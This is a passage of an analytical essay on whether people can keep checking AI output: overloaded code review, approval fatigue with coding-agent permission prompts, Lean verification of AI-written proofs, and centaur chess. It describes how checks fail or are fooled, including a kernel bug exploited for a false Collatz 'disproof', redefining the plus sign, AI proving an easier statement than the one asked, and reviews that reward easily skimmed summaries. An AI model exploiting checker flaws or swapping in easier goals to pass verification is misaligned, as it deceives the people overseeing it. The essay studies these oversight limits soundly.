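Programmers check much of their code with tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. A team can rerun its tests after every change with almost no effort, but the tests detect only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Code review catches some of the others. A developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it and either comments or approves it before the team merges it into the main program.

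Agents introduced a third kind of check, the approval prompt. An agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. The user can then prevent damage that a later review couldn't undo, such as the deletion of a customer database.

Reviews and prompts can fail because people don't pay attention, as in most of the experiments described earlier, or because there is too much to check. Suppose a developer has ten hours a week for reviews and a careful review takes half an hour, so the developer can review 20 pull requests a week. If colleagues start to submit 40, the developer could still check any one of them, but half will go without a careful review, however alert the developer is. Bonuses and planted errors don't give the developer more time, and may even reduce the number of reviews by making each one more thorough.

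### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. By comparing developers before and after they took up AI, the researchers attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to the tools. They could not tell how much of the rest of the increase came from AI.

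The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people doing reviews grew only 1.5 times. Reviewing changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Human effort increased even though the percentage of pull requests with a human comment fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no human had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

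The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But the median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers who still read everything had more to read.

Review didn't get faster, either. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They were about as likely as the others to get a human review, so the decline in reviewing affected all code. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours to complete before volume rose, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through human review.

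Public code shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Review fell as signs of automation increased, but that doesn't prove the agents caused the fall.

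Many teams hope that AI reviewers will take on the extra work. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI review because they have too much to review. But 89% of developers in the paper's survey said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, which gives them something else to check, and nothing in the survey indicates that AI review solves the problem.

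### What undone changes reveal about quality

Despite this, He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the missing reviews would have caught many serious bugs, one would expect some increase in reverts or bug fixes.

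But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of repairing it. AI makes repairs easier, so developers may now fix faulty changes that they would once have reverted. Bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. An unexploited security hole doesn't cause a revert, and neither does a clumsy design that will make later changes harder. He and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out slower harm.

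It is also possible that the lost reviews never caught many bugs, or that the automated reviewers caught the same ones. Human checking would then have declined at least partly because it no longer improved the code, which would be less worrying than neglect or overload. A company could find out by planting known bugs in pull requests and comparing what automated reviewers catch with and without human help. This test would not measure how much colleagues learn about the program by reviewing each other's code. If fewer people read each change, fewer will know the code well enough to judge the next one.

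### Work that waits for people

When AI produces more than people can check, either the checks become less thorough or the work piles up. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly did the first, since it still merged 85% of its pull requests, down from 91%. Work also piled up for a while. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took more than about 114 hours.

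Work is more likely to pile up where nobody can safely skip a step, as with security flaws. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, written a repair, tested it and released it. If an AI reports 500 flaws a month and the maintainers can deal with 100, the backlog grows by 400 a month even if every report is correct. AI can write repairs too, but a bad repair to widely used software can do more harm than the original flaw, so somebody still has to check the repairs.

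### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission for each action can interrupt its user hundreds of times a day. Users then keep approving but stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this problem as part of a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would, and foresee the consequences, usually while doing their own work. As the agent does more, the person understands less of what they are supposed to judge.

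Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers described the shortcuts they take with coding agents. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also grew so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

The paper also describes how tired reviewers could make future AI worse. Developers often use approvals as evidence that a system did well, and they count a tired reviewer's approval as much as a careful one's. Training could then favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make people even less likely to look closely. This is a prediction, but it resembles what Wen and colleagues saw when they trained models on approval from people who couldn't recognise a right answer.

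Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best figures on approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check in which an AI reviews each action and blocks those that look harmful, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

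The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands and raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the most likely explanation for the small gain is that most testers weren't reading them. Testers who did read them might have added more. Paying testers for each dangerous command they caught would have been a good test of this explanation, but Anthropic didn't try it.

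These figures call for caution because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to justify its business decision to make auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans that August. It reports that serious unrequested harm was less common in real sessions with auto mode (2.4%) than in those with manual approval (6.3%), but the comparison covers only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

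Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks worked against its newest models with auto mode on. This result is reassuring about those attacks, but attackers can keep inventing new ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to systems customers depend on.

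### Asking people fewer questions

Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving human attention for decisions that need it. An agent could work freely within set limits, let a program do the routine checks, and present related changes for review as a batch. Anthropic's data give this idea some support. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. They may reject a plan because they changed their minds rather than found a mistake, but they could hardly reject so many without reading some of them.

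Mitchell and colleagues also list planted errors, compulsory breaks, and regular work without AI as remedies. These could improve attention, but they take time that reviewers already lack. A team with too much to review would have to slow its agents down, hire more reviewers, or decide which work people will no longer check.

Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete. They say that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. The second point is a good reason to keep asking people what they want, but a weaker reason to have them approve each command, which an automated check already does better in Anthropic's test.

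### What experienced users do

Many users had stopped approving each action before auto mode became the default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a sign that these users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more sceptically, as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

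Users' reasons for interrupting support the sceptical reading. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In many of the others, the agent was too slow or the user already had enough help. If that share is the same at every level of experience, experienced users supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns and new users in about 1.6%. Nobody knows how many turns needed correcting. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, so the data can't show that experience changed anyone's habits.

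Oversight was also less common on harder work. In the business data, people were involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step is impractical when a task has many steps. The agent partly makes up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. That helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

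### Out of the loop, or higher up in it

Anthropic's staff may show where this leads. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents in employees' interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the agents still spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person.

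*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights the report's estimates of how long a person would need to read everything their agents write in a week. The estimates are 12 hours for marketing and communications staff, 43 for finance and accounting staff, and 424 for engineers and researchers, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At the assumed reading speed, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words. Much of this output is presumably not worth reading, and no manager reads everything their staff write, but even a 5% sample would take an engineer 21 hours.

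Employees have responded by managing their agents in bulk. They write instructions for groups of agents, have one agent review another's output, and build agents that sort other agents' requests. The report calls this "meta-work", and its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. As far as the records show, quality hasn't suffered. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, notes that engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This measure has the same weaknesses here as in He and colleagues' study.

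These employees have arguably moved to a higher level of the loop. Senior engineers have always relied on other people to check the details, and a person who sets the goals and chooses the tests can have more influence than one who approves every command. But someone at that level catches only the errors visible from there. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, 30 in its plans and 70 in how it carries them out. A perfect review of the plans catches the 30 and leaves the other 70 to tests and AI reviewers, which may share the agent's blind spots. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study ran into this problem when they accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

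The person also depends on AI to choose what to bring to their attention. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. An agent that sorts these requests saves a lot of time, but if it mistakes an urgent problem for a minor one, the engineer may never hear about it.

We therefore can't tell from the growth of meta-work whether people are still in control, because it reflects what they work on rather than which errors they catch. A company could learn more by planting a serious error in an agent's work and seeing whether it reaches a person and whether that person stops it. If it never reaches anyone, people are no longer checking for errors of that kind, however busy they are with their agents.

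Anthropic is also hiring fewer of the junior staff who would normally grow into this supervisory role. Their share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, while hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as junior ones, and Catalini and colleagues raise the same worry with their missing junior loop. One company can hire people who learned their judgement elsewhere, but this stops working if every company does it.

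## AI-written mathematics as a test case

Programmers often skip reviews for lack of time, but they could usually judge the code if they read it. Mathematicians now face a harder test. In 2026, AI proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, so people had to check work they had been unable to produce. They had a big advantage over most other checkers, because a proof is either valid or it isn't, and they didn't have to wait years for results to judge it. If people can keep checking a system that is better than they are, one would expect them to manage it in mathematics.

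### Reading the proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a kind of square grid was close to the best arrangement, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

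OpenAI published the result together with a paper by nine outside mathematicians, who had verified, shortened and commented on the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), describes their version as "somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". This is good evidence that they understood the argument, since it is hard to generalise a proof without knowing which parts matter.

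Experts could still check AI-written mathematics in late November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, which settled a question that had been open for decades. The three researchers who published it credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They carefully verified the argument, then made it simpler and clearer.

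### Confirming a counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture took much less work to refute than to read about. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. Roughly, it holds that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the example that the AI model Fable helped to find. It turns three numbers x, y and z into three new ones:

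- *(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)*
- *y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*
- *2x − 3x²y − x³z*

A patient reader can confirm with pen and paper that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last line comes to 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The remaining step is to show that the map never sends two nearby points to the same place. If it did, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant would have to be zero somewhere, but it is −2 everywhere.

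As with the factors of 8,633, readers can check the example without trusting whoever found it. But the calculation does little to explain why the example exists. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to be zero, but a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao compared this to a miracle and wrote his post to make it less mysterious.

Few famous problems have an answer this short. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all maps, but a proof that a claim holds in every case may run to hundreds of pages.

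### What a proof checker does

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximations is extremely hard for many optimisation problems. On November 23, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. These proofs came with versions in Lean, a language and proof checker that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

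A proof checker works like this:

1. Somebody writes the theorem's statement in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof, usually with commands that each stand for many small steps.
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof that leaves nothing out.
4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, goes through this proof and accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules of logic.
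5. Lean lists the axioms, which are the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them.

Suppose a proof shows that 12 divides some number *n*, cites a theorem that 3 divides every multiple of 12, and concludes that 3 divides *n*. The kernel confirms that the theorem has a proof, that both steps concern the same *n*, and that the conclusion is exactly what the theorem gives. The proof may contain millions of steps, all as routine as this one.

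It therefore makes no difference whether the AI that wrote the proof is brilliant, careless or dishonest. If the AI made a mistake, the expanded proof contains an invalid step, and the kernel rejects it. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whereas a human referee might accept an impressive argument from a famous author.

Lean has three standard axioms, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference. One of them allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. If a proof uses any other axiom, its author has assumed something extra, perhaps even the theorem itself. Extra assumptions can be legitimate if somebody checks them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that assumes two earlier results from the literature. The team compared both by hand with the original sources.

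### When the checker has a bug

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug.

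Until then, a malicious author could have "proved" any statement. One remedy is to run the proof through a second, independently written kernel. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, confirm that one such kernel, nanoda, did not share the bug. But Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda.

This matters more as AI improves, because a system able to discover new mathematics could presumably find new bugs too. Lean's manual already puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends precautions suited to that risk.

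### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with "no paper to explain them" (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). A person reading one line every five seconds would need about twelve working years to finish.

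The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Eight days before its release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions that people should ask about AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers all four:

- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it.
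- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did, and their computers all produced the same file of the raw proof.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several independent ones accepted it. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

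The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. The copy took up 61.6 gigabytes, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Nanoda checked it in just under 28 minutes and con-leche in three and a quarter minutes.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that he ran them with Claude Code, so an AI from the same family as the proof's co-author helped to check it. This isn't worrying because the AI only had to start programs whose results don't depend on who starts them, and many other people ran the same kinds of check.

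AI models can now formalize mathematical proofs at a speed that would have been unthinkable a decade or two ago. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formally proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's models turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

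### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem also shows what the kernel can't check. The theorem is that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right at first glance:

*for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ*

In Lean, however, the natural numbers ℕ include zero. If a, b and c are 0 and n is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0, which is true. The formal statement is therefore false, and an AI could refute it in a line or two. Every kernel would accept the refutation, and somebody could announce a machine-checked disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof would be valid, but it would not answer Fermat's question. To repair the statement, one must add that a, b and c are greater than zero.

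An author can also mislead on purpose. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, showed that one extra line could redefine the plus sign as multiplication. Lean then accepted a proof that "1 + 0 = 0", and several of its standard checks failed to detect the trick. The separate statement file in the Riemann check guards against it by giving every symbol its usual meaning.

A more ordinary danger, Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, is that an AI replaces a hard problem with an easier one and proves the easier one. Readers can also assume that Lean code covers more than it does. Xena reports that of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that the code did. One of these papers proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary.

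Aaronson is impatient with people who dismiss AI proofs because the Lean version differs slightly from the written one. He is right if only the arguments differ, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one. But if the theorem statements differ, Lean has checked a different theorem from the one in the paper.

So a person still has to decide what question to ask and check that the formal statement matches it. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to fit the proof. The statement is a few lines long, compared with 17 million for the proof.

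Other statements are much longer. Another company, Axiom, used AI to write a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, which AI also wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it.

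That is decent evidence against some mistakes. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if the list contained an extra entry, the theorem would only be weaker, and the proof could still go through. Mathematicians could find such an error by reading the definitions, which is the one check that still requires them, but they may neglect to do it.

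### Correct but not understood

Levy argues that checking is good for people because it makes them look at the evidence for themselves. Proof checkers let people check a proof without doing that. The Lean community established in a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but running the checks didn't teach anyone why. Four days later, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation.

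The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. After a first evening with the paper, she thought it impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction as "alien craziness". She made some progress by asking Astra to collect claims scattered across the text. This use of AI is promising, but Lean certifies only the formal proof, and an AI's explanation of it could still be wrong.

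The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. That standard is demanding, because mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they never read. Until recently, though, they could assume at least the author understood the proof, and they could ask the author about it.

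Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own, so Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to slides on Lean's website (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

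However, this work depends on people being willing to do it. One mathematician on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), called turning an AI proof of more than 100 pages into a proper article "monumental and thankless", and thought AI companies should do it themselves. A month after the October release, *Disarming the AI Bomb* (2026) reported that most mathematicians the blogger had spoken to were in no rush to read the papers. Some wondered whether the field should decipher them at all or simply move on.

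An engineer who only needs a correct formula doesn't have to understand its proof, but a mathematician needs to understand the subject to find the next theorem or to notice that a formal statement doesn't capture the intended question. If people stop studying proofs because a program has already checked them, they may eventually lose the skill needed for the remaining human check.

### The verification burden

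Yaniv Romano, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, warned in September 2026 of a "verification burden". AI can produce complex results in seconds, he said, but people may need months or even years to confirm them (Technion, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?*, 2026).

The Riemann check came two months later and took a day, so the warning doesn't hold for results with a full formal proof and a trusted statement. It applies much better to other results. Fewer than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 for people to read. The AI spent an average of about three hours on each result. If an expert needed two weeks to referee a paper, one person would need about 16 years to referee those 400. The papers do need careful reading, since a sign error has already led to the retraction of three of them.

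Mathematicians are looking for ways to share the work of checking AI-written mathematics. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a public site where they can examine, correct and eventually validate AI results. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving any promising argument to two or three other models to find errors, then reading it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive because the models' errors are not independent.

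The better long-term answer is probably to ask AI for a formal proof with every result. The person who benefits from the claim then does the work of making it easy to check, and journals could require the proof before any human referee starts to read.

### Questions without a formal statement

Some software can have the same kind of guarantee. A team could prove that a compression program always restores exactly the file it started with. As with the contractor's code, the proof covers only what is in the specification, so the program might still crash on a damaged file. The proof also relies on a correct account of how the computer behaves. Even so, a proof that covers every possible input is far stronger than tests that cover a few thousand.

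In medicine, as with the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, a proof checker can confirm that a calculation is valid but not that it addresses the right question. Suppose an operation gives a patient a 70% chance of five more years and a 30% chance of dying at once, while the patient would live exactly three years without it. If the formal goal is to maximise the average length of life, the operation is the better choice, because it gives an average of 3.5 years rather than 3. But a patient who mostly wants to attend a daughter's wedding next summer should refuse, because the operation cuts the chance of being there from 100% to 70%.

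The 70% figure also has to come from outside the proof. A proof checker can establish what follows from it, but someone has to estimate it from data on real patients, and no axiom can show that those patients resemble this one.

In law, whether a contract clause is enforceable depends partly on how a judge would interpret words like "reasonable", which legislators often leave vague on purpose. In politics, people disagree about the goal. Anyone who formally defined a fair tax system would have to decide most of the disputed questions in doing so, and a proof that a policy met the definition would convince only people who accepted that definition.

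*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that informal review by experts won't keep up with AI and that formal methods will have to do more of the checking. The essay also suggests that knowing what a human wants "may be inseparable from being one". This is speculative, since an AI might learn to predict a patient's wishes better than the patient's doctor. But somebody still has to ask people for their agreement, because predicting what they want doesn't secure it.

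Many practical questions have a part that a machine can check. A program can verify that a dose follows the chosen formula and stays below the legal maximum, or that a tax bill follows from the stated income. Doctors and lawyers could then spend their time checking whether the formula suits the patient or the client reported their income honestly. The amount of human work saved would depend on how often serious errors occur in the arithmetic rather than in those judgements.

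## Chess, driving and medicine, where human checking has been reduced or removed

Lean can replace a human referee because it applies the rules of logic without fail. Most other work has no such checker, so people who want to stop reviewing a machine's output have to judge the machine by its record. Chess players have gone furthest, car companies have removed one kind of human check, and medicine has barely begun.

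### The first centaurs

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. A year later, he played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player could consult an engine, a program that searches for good moves and rates positions. The players made the plans, used the engine to look for blunders, and chose every move themselves. The match ended 3–3. Such partnerships between a player and an engine became known as centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth.

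In eight large online tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams could go further and use as many people and programs as they liked, a format called freestyle chess. Two American amateurs won the first, although many people had expected the grandmasters to win. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reports that Kasparov concluded that managing several engines well could make up for weaker chess skill.

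In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what a person could add to a chess engine. People could steer the engine away from unpromising moves, decide when it had searched long enough, and set traps for an opponent's program whose openings they knew. They could also run several programs, notice where their answers differed, and have them analyze those positions further. Cowen thought this last contribution would remain useful longest. It lets a person decide what to check even if they couldn't find the best move alone.

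### How much better the teams were

To say when a human stops helping, one first has to define helping. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* treats a team's performance as a function of computing budget (*K*) and minutes of human time (*L*):

*performance = f(K, L)*

The human's marginal value is how much performance changes with each extra minute of human time when the computing budget is fixed. It can be positive, zero or negative.

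Ciancarini and Pareschi separate two comparisons that people often confuse:

- *augmentation = team's performance − person's performance alone*
- *synergy = team's performance − performance of the better partner alone*

Suppose a grandmaster has a rating of 2,800, an engine 3,500, and the two together 3,450. The pair is rated 650 points above the grandmaster alone, so augmentation is 650, but 50 points below the engine alone, so synergy is −50. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found positive augmentation and negative synergy on average across human-AI experiments.

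The freestyle teams had a better claim to synergy, but the evidence is less clear than their reputation suggests. Computer chess expert Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and a similar number by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entries had 85 of the top 100 performances by share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, but they did slightly worse than the engines on average error size.

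The second result is partly unfair to the teams, because the programs had more time in many of the engine games. The first is partly unfair to the engines, because a move that Stockfish ranks second may be just as good as its first choice. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) states that centaurs outperformed the best machines in these tournaments. That is probably right in general, although an entry linked to the chess computer Hydra won the second event.

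### When the human stopped helping

The advantage of adding a person to an engine disappeared first in fast games. Cowen reported that by 2013 people had long been unable to improve on an engine in games of 30 or 60 seconds. Some enthusiasts on a computer chess forum thought this had become true of 90-minute games too, but believed people still helped when they had a day for each move. It had also become harder to know which program to trust. A person could once remember that a particular engine misunderstood blocked positions, but the better engines had fewer obvious weaknesses.

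In a 2017 freestyle chess tournament with $20,000 in prizes, the engine Zor came first and the best centaur, a human-computer team, came third. One tournament isn't enough to show that engines do better without humans. In 2024, Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* said that having a human choose between engines had made no sense for years, and that a program now made the choice.

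*Modeling the Centaur* suggests that people struggled to add anything to a strong chess engine because it was hard to tell when they were right and the engine was wrong. The study paired Leela, a very strong engine, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, and tested ways of choosing which of the two should make each move. Ideal choices would have improved play a lot, because Maia was sometimes right when Leela was wrong. But a chess expert could identify only a small part of these cases, and extra chess knowledge soon stopped improving the choice.

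Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move and the rules allow engines, is the best place to look for a remaining human contribution. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how that contribution has changed. In one of his earlier games, the engines of the time favoured a line that would have left him a pawn ahead in an endgame he couldn't win. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame, too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with another new move that a human had thought of and a computer had confirmed.

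Then engines began to use neural networks, and wins became rare. Hans Berliner had won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

No one won a game on the board in the next final. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten counted as wins for the opponents of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, who had died, and those ten players share the title. In the following final, 54% of the games had finished by the summer of 2026, and all of them were draws (Tani, 2026).

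That makes roughly 183 draws in a row. If the games were independent, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% of games between such players produce a winner. The finalists surely differ in skill and diligence, so someone should have won a game if those differences still mattered much.

This doesn't quite prove that the human adds nothing, because every finalist is a person with an engine and nobody entered an engine on its own. Perhaps the people are all preventing losses that a lone engine would suffer. Chess may also be a draw with perfect play, in which case the teams already get the best result possible against each other. An easy and direct test would be to enter a few engines with good hardware and no human help, and see whether they lose.

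A player can stay in the loop without making a chess engine's results worse, but only by accepting every move it suggests. The harm comes from overruling the engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention at this stage an "asymmetric error channel", because a human has many chances to spoil a good move and few to improve one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly warns that a human contribution that helped when programs were imperfect may become neutral or harmful.

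### Whether chess is a fair precedent

The pseudonymous writer Gwern was scathing about centaurs, or human-machine teams, in a 2018 comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*. Kasparov and Cowen had presented centaur chess as a model for future work, and Gwern thought this had encouraged complacency, since anyone could see that engines would keep improving. By Gwern's estimate, the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. The often-quoted prediction that no useful human-machine combination will last more than ten years comes from avturchin's title, while the quoted comment is about games and gives no deadline for other fields.

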